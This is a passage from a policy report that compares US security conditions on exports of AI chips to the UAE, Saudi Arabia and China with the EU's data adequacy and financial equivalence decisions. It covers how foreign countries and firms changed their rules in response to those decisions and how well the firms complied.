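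In a January 2026 memo, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements. Soliman wants more of these sales, but he objects that chipmakers and data-centre operators can't plan large investments around rules they haven't seen.

Secrecy also limits the conditions' influence beyond the two companies. A data centre in Kenya or India can't copy a security standard that only BIS, G42 and Humain have read, and a Gulf regulator would find it hard to turn one into a national rule. BIS published the Diffusion Rule's entire list of duties, including the response time for the perimeter alarm, so most of a standard can evidently be made public. Details that would help thieves, such as where the guards stand, can reasonably stay secret.

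The approvals covered only a small share of the chips the planned projects would need. The Middle East Institute memo estimates that one gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. If BIS wants to make later approvals depend on how the companies behave, a small first batch makes sense, because the companies have much more to gain by complying than they have already received.

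No one appears to have published how many of these 70,000 chips have reached G42 and Humain. The department's statement gave no delivery dates, and the Middle East Institute memo asked for a defined period between approval and delivery. Without delivery figures or published conditions, outsiders can't tell whether BIS held back any chips until the companies met its terms.

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

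BIS relaxed the terms for the UAE considerably in July 2026. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), kept the licence requirement for advanced chips in general but exempted a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
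- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these recipients can import and no security standard for their data centres. General bans on certain end uses and end users still apply, and every final user of the chips must be on the approved list.

Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The new rule doesn't list any security measures that would entitle a company to approval, whereas applicants for validated status under the Diffusion Rule could read the requirements in advance.

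BIS expects G42 and Core42 to have become American companies by 6 April 2027, when their exemption expires. If they haven't, they must apply to keep their approved status. The rule doesn't specify what becoming an American company would involve.

The security argument for this is that American authorities could investigate and punish a company based in the United States much more easily, without needing an extradition. But moving a company under American jurisdiction is almost the opposite of spreading standards to another country. G42 might follow stricter rules while the law for every other data centre in Abu Dhabi stayed the same.

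The exemption may also have weakened the conditions BIS had imposed eight months earlier. Special conditions lapse once goods no longer need a licence, so G42 could have a case that it no longer has to follow the November 2025 conditions, unless BIS preserved them in a separate agreement. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports the position of Core42 and its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, that the change will improve security. Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that benefit, and the rule contains little that outsiders could use to check the claim.

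BIS justified the new status mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. In the Federal Register notice, it cites the country's help against Iran, its position as a shipping hub and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It also calls the UAE a regional leader in export controls and mentions an American export control officer stationed there. This is some evidence that the UAE works in practice to prevent diversion, but BIS traces the cooperation back decades, so the offer of AI chips can't have produced all of it. BIS does not list the safety of AI models among its reasons.

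Qatar may be the next country to get a US chip deal. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a post on a web agency's blog, reports that Qatar can import up to 300,000 chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 would go to the Qatari company Qai and 200,000 to American-run data centres. The post also says that parts of the deal are unconfirmed and that the US government has not published all the details, so the numbers deserve little weight for now.

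### Conditions on selling chips to China

The most detailed published conditions of this period apply to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

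To get this treatment, the exporter has to make a series of certifications, several of which protect American customers. It must show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Its total exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in processing performance, can't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for US use, it could send up to 500,000 to China, regardless of how well the Chinese buyers behaved.

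Another group of certifications deals with who will use the chips:

1. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no forbidden party will have remote access to them.
2. It obtains a description of how the Chinese buyer checks its customers, and gives this to BIS.
3. It lists the cloud customers who are expected to use the chips remotely, if they or their parent companies are based in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
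4. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter verifies that the buyer or its cloud customers will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The fourth item, on model weights, is better understood as a control on diversion, because it restricts whom a Chinese company may give a model to and doesn't require any protection against theft. Read literally, it would stop a cloud customer from publishing its weights, since the customer can't disclose in advance everyone who might download them. Publishing weights is common among Chinese developers, and the Diffusion Rule expressly allowed it. The January rule doesn't address publication.

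The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security. The summary of the rule refers to "sufficient security procedures", but the conditions set no minimum and include nothing like the Diffusion Rule's annual assessment by an accredited outsider. BIS can reject an application if it finds the description unconvincing, so the requirement has some force, but a buyer can't know beforehand what would be enough.

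The January rule requires an independent laboratory to test a sample of the chips before each shipment leaves the United States, to confirm their processing performance, memory and connection speeds. This is meant to stop exporters from shipping chips more powerful than the licence allows. It is not a safety evaluation, because nobody examines the models that Chinese companies train on the chips.

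The rules for the laboratory are still good. The laboratory must be based in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. Bureau of Industry and Security officials can disqualify a laboratory at any time. Case-by-case review is then suspended for exporters that use it until they find another laboratory. A government that wanted independent tests of AI models could borrow much of this design, although measuring a chip's speed is far simpler than determining whether a model is dangerous.

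The American exporter, not the Chinese buyer, signs these certifications. Nvidia would be vouching for how a company in Shenzhen screens customers and guards its buildings, based mostly on information from the company itself. Until someone checks what happens at the site, the Chinese buyer's compliance remains at the first level, a promise.

### A worldwide draft and an export programme

By early March 2026 the Commerce Department had drafted a new worldwide rule that would have replaced the Diffusion Rule. Its conditions became stricter as purchases grew, with thresholds near 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. They included site visits, assurances from the buyer's government and, for the largest purchases, matching investment in the United States.

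The draft would have applied the Gulf bargain to everyone. Site visits and government assurances can help prevent diversion, and assurances might also cover the security of model weights. Matching investment helps with neither, and only rich countries could have offered it on the necessary scale. A poorer country with excellent security might have been shut out of the top tier for lack of money. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, before any importer had to respond to it.

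President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to promote sales of American AI technology abroad. Groups of companies propose a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications for a particular country or region, and the government can help with financing and diplomacy. The companies must obey existing export controls, and their packages must include measures to secure AI models and systems.

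That last requirement could spread security practices quite effectively. A ministry that buys a package might get secure settings and monitoring from the start, without writing a standard itself. But the seller supplies the security as part of the product. The executive order doesn't call for the buyer's country to regulate AI or test models, and its goal is wide adoption of American technology. Because the programme is designed to win customers away from China, the US has little reason to impose demands that a Chinese supplier wouldn't make.

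### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

In November 2026 the United States returned to rules that apply to many countries at once. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips had been able to rent them from data centres elsewhere, largely because of an old legal interpretation. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export law.

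The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, leaves part of that interpretation in place but works around it by regulating the chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries.

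Suppose an operator in Portugal bought 5,000 H100s last year for European customers, and a Chinese company now wants to rent 2,000 of them. Although no chip would cross a border, the operator would be changing the chips' end use under the new rule, and export law treats such a change as a transfer that can require a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator took no part in the original export. The operator would have to apply to BIS before accepting the customer, or keep the rental below the threshold.

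Data centres in different buildings count together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be of limited use for training a very large model, which needs chips that communicate quickly, but could work well for running finished models.

The threshold is low compared with what frontier training takes. If 760 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ that the Diffusion Rule used to define the most advanced models. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as ones that suggest products in online shops, because BIS doesn't consider them a comparable security threat.

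Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects operators to investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership by companies from embargoed countries. These checks could be the rule's most lasting effect on importers, because an operator that builds a system to trace its customers' owners will probably use it for every customer.

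The data-centre licensing plan from Trager and colleagues would create the same kind of gatekeeper at a similar scale. Under the November rule, however, the operator checks where a customer is headquartered, not whether it develops AI safely. A reckless developer headquartered in Brazil or France can therefore rent as many chips as it can afford without triggering this control.

The rule's second main part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the necessary reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

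When a local operator in one of these five countries applies for a licence, BIS can attach conditions to it. It could require guards, protected weights or anything else it considers necessary. But an American competitor in the same country can import the same chips without a licence, even if its security is worse. The local company can't remove that disadvantage by improving its data centre, so the exemption rewards nationality, much as the UAE list does.

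BIS is also putting pressure on governments by watching for countries that tolerate evasion and threatening them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The Diffusion Rule had offered governments more chips in return for security assurances, whereas the November rule mostly threatens to punish them for failing to stop evasion. A government might respond by passing a law against diversion, but the threat would give it no reason to pass one on model testing.

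Importers may find it hard to predict what comes next. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented for a BIS rule. The rule is also interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold could change.

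### Which kinds of obligation each instrument contains

| Instrument | Diversion control | Weight security | Safety evaluation | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Customer checks | Restricted areas under consideration | General promise of responsible AI; no known testing duty | Removal of Chinese equipment |
| US–UAE partnership, May 2025 | Closer alignment of national security rules | No published standard | None published | Investment in US data centres of at least equal size |
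| US–Saudi partnership, November 2025 | Protection of US technology | No published standard | None published | Wider investment pledge |
| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | Reporting; details unpublished | "Security"; details unpublished | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Approved users only; end-use bans | None in the rule | None | G42 and Core42 to become US companies or reapply |
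| China rule, January 2026 | Customer checks, list of remote users, limits on passing on weights | Description of physical security, with no set minimum | None; laboratories test only the chips | Priority for US customers; 50% volume cap |
| Draft global rule, March 2026 (withdrawn) | Site visits and government assurances | Possibly through assurances | None reported | Matching investment in the US |
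| American AI Exports Program | Compliance with export controls | Security measures in each package | None required of buyers | Purchase of American technology |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Limits on Chinese customers; licences for five countries | None | None | None |

None of the published terms requires an importer to evaluate a model for dangerous behaviour. The unpublished conditions for G42 and Humain could conceivably include such a duty, but the Commerce Department mentioned only security and reporting, and it would probably have mentioned a safety requirement when announcing a controversial sale. Diversion control appears in every row and is becoming more detailed. By contrast, the Diffusion Rule set out precise measures for protecting weights, but the rules BIS has published since then contain no comparable standard.

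## What countries and firms changed to keep receiving EU personal data

Little is known about how importers respond to conditions on chip exports, because the conditions are recent and often secret. The European Union's data adequacy decisions, which allow personal data to be sent to a country without extra safeguards, have a public record going back to 2000. To win or keep one, some countries rewrote their privacy laws, and others added rules that protect only data from Europe. American companies could instead join a self-certification scheme, and researchers checked several times whether members kept their promises.

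### How the Commission judges another country's law

Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets the European Commission grant adequacy to a whole country or to one sector within it. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* describes the formal steps, which usually follow a long negotiation:

1. The Commission studies the country's law and practice and holds talks with its government, which informally commits to bringing its rules closer to the EU's.
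2. The Commission proposes a decision.
3. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an opinion. The Commission doesn't have to follow it.
4. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a committee, which can block it.
5. The Commission adopts the decision, and personal data can then flow to the country as freely as it does between EU members.
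6. The Commission reviews the decision, normally every four years, and can suspend, amend or withdraw it.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision if they think the Commission has exceeded its powers.

Since a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the test has been whether a country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the rules don't have to be identical. In its decision on South Korea, the European Commission (2022) said it judges "the foreign system as a whole", including how well the authorities supervise and enforce people's rights. It also examines when police and intelligence agencies can obtain the data.

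Judging other countries' laws by their results suits a demand for national legislation, because each legislature can write rules that fit its own legal system. A data-centre operator could have accepted the American standards and assessors in the AI Diffusion Rule, but another country's parliament could hardly have written them into law.

Outside experts have less influence over adequacy decisions than the formal steps suggest. Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan analysed 15 decisions and the regulators' opinions on them in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?* (2025). Before the GDPR, the board's predecessor dealt directly with applicants. For example, it wrote to the Israeli authorities about issues that needed reform, and asked further questions after they replied with a long report. The board now tends to give its opinion after the Commission and the other country have largely settled the matter.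 It still had "a number of concerns" about Japan when the Commission approved the country. The member states' committee had never blocked a decision.

The Commission also has trade reasons to approve a partner. McCullagh (2025), in *EU adequacy assessments*, concludes that these led it in the past to accept countries that fell short of EU standards. McCullagh finds that the criteria are now stricter but that the Commission still applies them inconsistently. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict of interest over chips because it both promotes and licenses American exports.

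### What a country gains from adequacy

Without an adequacy decision, companies generally use contract clauses that cover only the firms that sign them. Since a 2020 court ruling, the sender must also assess whether the destination country's law would undermine the contract. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, explains that an adequacy decision can cover every company in a country automatically, without the extra cost.

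EU approval can also open other markets. According to the European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decisions* (2024), countries including Argentina, Colombia, Israel, Morocco, Switzerland and Uruguay have laws that treat countries with EU adequacy as safe destinations for personal data. Chip suppliers could do something similar. If Japan, the Netherlands and the United States all accepted one finding about an importer's AI law, the finding would be worth more to the importer, and an importer without it would have fewer other suppliers to turn to.

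Refusing a country an adequacy decision harms it much less than refusing it advanced chips, because its companies can use contracts to receive EU data but can't easily replace Nvidia's chips. This suggests a chip supplier should be able to ask for more than the EU does. However, adequacy benefits more companies. Every bank, airline and software company that handles European data has a reason to want its government to pass the necessary law. A chip licence benefits only the named buyer, which may see no advantage in having its competitors follow the same rules.

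### Japan's separate rules for European data

The European Commission approved transfers of personal data to Japan in January 2019. Japanese law still differed from the GDPR in several ways, so Japan added Supplementary Rules that applied only to data from the EU. According to the Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023), the rules widened the categories of sensitive data and restricted how companies could pass European data on to other countries. They also gave people rights over records that a company would delete within six months, which Japanese law did not do at the time. Japan's privacy regulator can enforce the rules, and people in the EU can rely on them in Japanese courts.

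Suppose a Tokyo hotel received one guest's details from a travel agency in Lyon and another's from an agency in Osaka, and planned to delete both after five months. The guest whose details came from Lyon would have had a right to see the hotel's records, but the other guest would not.

Japan's separate rules had the force of law, so they were much stronger than a company's promise. But Japan protected no more data than its deal with the EU required, like a chip importer that secures only its licensed site.

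Japan later extended some of this protection to all personal data, wherever it came from. The reform, passed in 2020, covered people's rights over short-lived records and the rules on informed consent to transfers abroad. It took effect in April 2022, a little over three years after the adequacy decision. Japan also brought its public authorities under the same law and regulator as private companies.

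The 2020 reform also created a new difference from EU law. To help businesses analyse their records, it introduced lighter rules for pseudonymised data, which cannot identify a person unless combined with other information. After discussions with the Commission, Japan's regulator amended the Supplementary Rules in March 2023 to keep European data under the fuller protection and limit pseudonymised European data to statistical uses. A country can therefore bring its law closer to the EU's on some points, move away on others, and keep its access by applying special rules to European data.

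The Commission found little evidence about how well companies followed the Supplementary Rules. Japan's regulator reported that it had received no complaints about them and opened no investigations. It generally preferred to give advice rather than issue orders, and was still only considering whether to make random checks. Its web page for foreigners with questions was labelled "Japanese only", although the regulator said it could in principle help in English.

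The absence of complaints could mean that companies complied, or that people in Europe didn't know which Japanese companies had their data or how to complain about them. This problem would be worse for security conditions on chips. If an operator stops vetting its staff, nobody outside the building is harmed until someone steals a model, so a regulator that waits for complaints will probably receive none.

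Expanding access in stages gives a country a reason to keep improving its data protection after it has won approval. The EU's decision on Japan covers only transfers to businesses, but in September 2025 the two sides reported significant progress in talks about extending it to universities, research and the public sector, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Michael McGrath and TEZUKA Satoru* (2025). The Commission had written in 2023 that Japan's broader law and stronger regulator might make this possible.

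### South Korea's reforms and its regulator

South Korea also started with special rules for European data. When the Commission approved data transfers to the country in December 2021, these rules clarified how companies could use the data, when they had to notify people about it, and when the regulator could order them to correct a violation.

Korea has since extended more of its special rules for European data to all personal data than Japan had by 2023. It amended its privacy law in 2023 and 2025. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2026) reports that three of the special protections now apply to all personal data, including limits on transfers to other countries and on an exemption for pseudonymised data. Korea will therefore revoke the special versions of these three, but other special rules remain. Its change on pseudonymised data brought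 the rules for everyone closer to the European standard, whereas Japan had kept a separate rule for European records.

The 2023 reform went well beyond those special rules. It strengthened safeguards against automated decisions, let people move their data between services, and required foreign companies to appoint an agent in Korea. The Commission wasn't responsible for all of these changes, but Korea's regulator consulted it closely when adapting the special rules to the new law. A Korean company importing American chips would not give Korea's regulator this kind of regular contact with a foreign regulator.

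Doubts remain about whether Korea's regulator is independent in practice. In the essay *Should the EU's adequacy criteria for international data transfers be changed?*, Ombiro, a law student in London, distinguishes between a regulator's independence on paper and its freedom to act in practice. The Commission examined how Korea appoints and dismisses its data protection commissioners, how it funds their agency, and what powers they have. But the agency sits under the prime minister. It took its present form only in August 2020, 16 months before the adequacy decision, so it had had little time to show that it would act against the government's wishes.

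The agency has since fined Google and Meta for collecting data illegally and investigated how DeepSeek and AliExpress transfer data across borders. These cases are good evidence that Korean privacy law is enforced, but weaker evidence that the agency is independent. All four companies are foreign, so punishing them doesn't require the agency to confront its own government or the country's largest employers.

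These cases also don't show whether companies follow the special rules for European data. The Commission recommended random compliance checks to Korea in July 2026, more than four years after approving data transfers there. It had recommended the same to Japan three years earlier. It still decided it could review both arrangements less often, every four years instead of every two for Japan and every three for Korea.

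Ombiro argues that the Commission has been inconsistent about evidence of how well regulators work in practice. Drawing on McCullagh's work, Ombiro notes that Burkina Faso, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia did not get adequacy decisions, partly because their regulators had too few cases or decisions to show how well they worked. Yet the Commission approved Argentina before its regulator had taken enforcement action or imposed sanctions. If a chip supplier judged AI regulators this unevenly, an importer might reasonably conclude that trade with the supplier mattered more than having a working regulator.

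### Eleven older decisions, and no country removed

The Commission approved eleven countries and territories between 2000 and 2012, under the law that preceded the GDPR: Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay. In January 2024 it published a review of them against the stricter modern test, and all eleven kept their access.

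Most had changed their data protection rules in the meantime. Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man adopted laws closely modelled on the GDPR. New Zealand and Switzerland carried out general reforms, and Uruguay added duties such as reporting data breaches. The European Commission wrote that the need to keep adequacy was one of the reasons for the reforms in several of these places, though it has an interest in presenting its decisions as influential.

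Five of the eleven are very small, with populations of roughly 53,000 to 103,000. They depend heavily on larger neighbours, and copying European law takes far fewer resources than designing their own. Guernsey's response to the GDPR is therefore a poor guide to how India or Brazil would respond to conditions on access to AI chips.

The larger partners often changed less. Israel introduced regulations in 2023 that gave extra protection only to data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). By contrast, the concession that the EU negotiated with Canada also benefited people outside Europe, such as those in Kenya and Peru. Canada had previously allowed only citizens, permanent residents and people present in the country to see and correct the data that federal authorities held about them, and it extended these rights to everyone.

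Lynskey and colleagues think the Commission was too generous. In 2001, European regulators advised Canada to give sensitive data specific protection, and said that companies should not pass European data on to other countries without a contract or comparable safeguards. More than two decades later, Canadian law still had no specific protection for sensitive data and required companies to do little more than be open about onward transfers. New Zealand's protection of sensitive data also had a gap. The Commission recommended that Israel put its new protections into an act of parliament, but renewed its access before it had done so.

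The Commission did not formally ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on the eleven renewals, apparently because it believes it needs one only when a country may lose adequacy. Lynskey and colleagues read the GDPR differently. Either way, the practice makes renewal easier than first approval, even though a regulator has more evidence to examine at renewal.

The review was also late. The GDPR calls for reviews every four years, but the Commission published this one more than five and a half years after the law took effect in May 2018, having delayed it to take account of a court ruling. Countries used part of that time to reform their laws. If a supplier of AI chips took as long to review its buyers, it would be judging them on rules written several generations of models earlier.

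### Britain and Brazil

The United Kingdom is a useful test of whether a country can loosen its data protection law and keep adequacy. It had the same rules as the EU when it left, and the Commission granted it adequacy in 2021 for a limited period. It then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies use personal data for listed purposes, such as catching offenders, without weighing the interests of the people concerned. Lynskey and colleagues doubted that this was compatible with European standards.

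The Commission extended the British adequacy decision by six months to study the new law, then renewed it on 19 December 2025, concluding that British protection was still essentially equivalent to the EU's (European Commission, 2025). The renewal lasts until 27 December 2031, according to the UEA Law School. Adequacy may have discouraged the UK from going further, but it did not stop the UK, a close partner, from weakening rights it had previously shared with the EU.

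Brazil is the newest country to receive an EU adequacy decision. The EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection rules in January 2026, and the EU's decision covers both the public and private sectors. Kanstinger (2026), in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, notes that the European Data Protection Board had highlighted how closely Brazilian law followed the GDPR. Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, counts 16 earlier adequacy decisions and describes Brazil's as part of a broader trade partnership with Latin American countries.

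Brazil passed its General Data Protection Law in 2018, more than seven years before the European Commission granted it adequacy. The Commission opened the formal procedure only in September 2025. Brazilian lawmakers may have hoped for adequacy when they passed the law, but they could not have been confident of getting it.

### What researchers found when American companies certified themselves

The United States had no general privacy law for the Commission to approve, so in 2000 the two sides agreed on a scheme called Safe Harbor. An American company could receive European data if it joined a public list and declared that it followed seven privacy principles. The Commerce Department ran the list but did not audit companies before adding them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could treat a company's declaration as deceptive if the company broke it.

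The FTC's power over a member depended on the company having published a promise. It was therefore doubtful whether the agency could act against the members that ignored the scheme most completely, those that published no privacy policy at all.

A review quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* found that after one year the scheme had few members, and many of them disregarded important principles.

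In 2004, five researchers from Belgium, Norway and the United States carried out a larger study for the Commission (Reidenberg, *EU Report on Safe Harbor*, 2004). They examined 10% of member companies in detail, or roughly 40 based on the Commission's later figure of 400 members that year. Fewer than half of the companies published privacy policies that reflected all seven principles, and some named no independent body to settle complaints. Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International E-news, Issue 32* reported that a "substantial minority" did not indicate in their policies that they complied with Safe Harbor.

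The best-known audit, *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly 2008), came from the consulting company Galexia. It started with the full membership list as of 17 October 2008 and removed entries that failed a series of checks.

| Reason for removing an entry | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | – | 1,597 |
| Duplicate or test entry, or no EU data collected | 26 | 1,571 |
| Certification no longer current | 462 | 1,109 |
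| Privacy policy unreachable, or silent about Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 |
| No information about who would settle disputes | 279 | 646 |
| Dispute service too expensive | 107 | 539 |
| Dispute service or privacy programme closed, or membership false | 34 | 505 |
| Policy available only with a password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorised seal or false claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

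Of the 1,109 current members, 348 (31%) passed. Only 54 of those 348 had extended their commitment to every kind of data. Connolly tested only one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and disputes, so the share that complied with all seven was probably lower.

The result depends partly on Connolly's judgement about cost. Two of the dispute services charged hundreds of dollars an hour, and Connolly removed companies that used them because the scheme required affordable help. Even if all 107 companies removed at that step had passed the later checks, only 455 companies, or 41% of current members, would have passed overall.

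Both audits checked only what companies had published, not how they handled people's data, so they don't show how many members kept their promises. If anything, this makes the results worse, because many companies had not even made those promises properly, and writing a complete privacy policy is far easier than following one.

### Six enforcement cases and hundreds of false claims

Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Private certification schemes had endorsed 36 of them. A government that relies on outside assessors to check data centres should therefore find out who pays the assessors and what happens to those that approve a bad site.

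The FTC brought cases against six companies over false membership claims in 2009. *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013) reported that the number of organisations making such claims had reached 427. Connolly complained that the FTC had chosen small companies although large ones were doing the same, and had imposed no sanctions. In one case, the FTC took no action over a company's failure to name its dispute service, which charged $4,000 to file a privacy complaint. The FTC later included Safe Harbor concerns in its cases against Google, Facebook and MySpace.

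The number of false claims rose, but membership grew too, so the share of claims that were false changed little. In 2008 there were 206 false claims and 1,109 current members, so about one claim in six was false. Connolly put the figure at one in seven in 2013, and enforcement had still not solved the problem.

Some disclosures had improved by 2013. More than 90% of Safe Harbor members had a public privacy policy and more than 80% gave at least basic information about the scheme, but over 30% still didn't say who would settle disputes. Publishing a policy takes a company almost no effort, whereas a usable complaints process exposes it to complaints.

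Connolly also found that one group, cloud providers, complied fairly well. With one or two important exceptions, those in the scheme met the main requirements on enforcement and disputes, and none of the major ones had falsely claimed membership. They typically had direct contracts with their customers as well as a general privacy policy. This is encouraging for conditions on access to chips, because cloud providers buy many of the chips. A bank that rents computing power can read the contract, demand changes and sue. But such customers would press for protection of their own data and models, and few would ask whether a rival's model had passed a safety test.

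Members could also leave Safe Harbor whenever they liked, and more than 1,000 left permanently. Customers who had given a company personal data while it was a member might never learn that it had left. The Court of Justice struck down the scheme in 2015.

The January 2026 rule on selling chips to China also relies on companies' certifications, though the Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse a licence if it doubts them. Researchers could measure Safe Harbor's failures because the membership list, the principles and the privacy policies were public. Outsiders could not do the same for the chip approvals given to G42 and Humain, because the conditions of those approvals are secret.

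### Would these countries have changed their laws anyway?

More than 100 countries have privacy laws but no adequacy decision, according to an April 2024 comment from Privacy Laws & Business, *EU adequacy decisions lead "the Brussels effect"*. Adequacy therefore can't be necessary for a country to adopt such a law, and it may not be the usual reason.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the broader process by which the size of the European market spreads EU rules abroad. A company that wants European customers follows EU rules, and may find it simplest to follow them everywhere. It then has a reason to support similar laws at home, because its competitors there may not have to follow the EU rules. The GDPR strengthens this effect by applying directly to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not the EU has found their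 country's data protection adequate.

The two effects are hard to separate because the countries that seek adequacy tend to trade heavily with Europe, and the Commission approves those whose laws are already close to the EU's. If countries with adequacy have better privacy laws than others, that may be why they were approved.

Trade figures have the same problem. The European Commission's *Commission finds that Republic of Korea continues to provide an adequate level* (2026), which announced the outcome of its Korean review, mentioned a trade relationship worth over €150 billion a year. That figure covers all trade between the EU and Korea, much of which would exist without adequacy. A good estimate would have to compare digital trade before and after an adequacy decision with trade between similar countries that had none. Even that would show only how valuable adequacy is, not whether a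 country changed its law to get it.

The strongest evidence that the EU's adequacy requirement changes other countries' laws is that Japan, Korea and Israel adopted rules that cover only European data. They had no domestic reason to protect a French customer's records more than a local customer's, so the EU almost certainly caused those rules. These are also the narrowest changes, however. General reforms protect many more people, but a country might have adopted them after a local scandal or because its own voters wanted them.

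Rules that started as special treatment and later became general law are especially informative, because the EU clearly influenced their original wording and the final versions cover everyone. Japan and Korea turned only some of their special rules into general law. This took three to five years, while both were already revising their privacy laws and meeting regularly with the Commission. A chip licence that names a single data centre doesn't set up such a process, but a government-to-government assurance might if it involved a regulator in the importing country and set a date for both sides to review the rules.

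Judging by the hundred countries without adequacy, copying may be an easier way to spread standards, because a legislature can borrow from the GDPR without the Commission's permission. A government could likewise copy a published standard for securing model weights or testing models, even if nobody offered it chips in return. But it would have less commercial reason to do so, because no market the size of the EU yet requires foreign data centres to meet such a standard.

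## What the EU's financial equivalence decisions secured abroad

Financial equivalence decisions cover much less of a country's law than data adequacy decisions do. The European Union might accept how a country supervises credit rating agencies, reject its rules on share trading, and never examine its insurance law. This narrow scope makes it easier to trace which rules a country changed and what it got in return.

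### How the Commission reaches a decision

The EU has no general law on equivalence. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) counted about 40 provisions in 17 laws that allow the Commission to judge foreign rules. By July 2019, the Commission had used them to make more than 280 decisions about more than 30 countries. The Commission's *What the EU is doing and why* lists newer decisions, up to December 2025, but gives no new total.

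The procedure varies by law, but the Commission generally compares the results of a country's rules with those of the EU's, and checks whether the rules are legally binding and whether the country's authorities supervise firms effectively. Specialist EU agencies usually advise it, and the country's regulators explain how their system works. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) advises on rating agencies and clearing houses. The Commission then normally publishes a draft for 30 days of public comment.

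The Commission can limit an equivalence decision, which is not a treaty, to certain firms or products, set an expiry date or attach conditions. A country that meets every criterion still has no right to a decision, or even to an assessment. The Commission also expects stronger assurances from countries whose markets EU firms use heavily, because a failure there would do more damage in Europe.

The reward for equivalence is more often relief from duplicate rules than entry to the EU market. Wang's doctoral thesis, *The role of the European Union equivalence regime in global capital markets* (2026), gives the example of Swiss insurers. Switzerland revised its rules on solvency, risk management and disclosure in 2014, partly in response to an inconclusive EU assessment, and the EU recognised them in 2015. Swiss insurance groups could then avoid a second layer of supervision by EU authorities,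 but they still needed an EU subsidiary to sell insurance there.

### Credit ratings and the April 2012 deadline

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. EU banks and insurers use ratings to work out how much capital they must hold against losses, and they must hold more for an investment without a usable rating. In 2009 the EU restricted this use to ratings from agencies that met its new standards. Three American firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, dominated the market, so making foreign ratings unusable would have hurt EU banks as well as the agencies.

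Foreign ratings could qualify in two ways. A large agency could set up an EU subsidiary to endorse its foreign ratings, provided the foreign rules were as stringent as the EU's. A smaller agency with no EU office could apply for certification, which required an equivalence decision about its home country.

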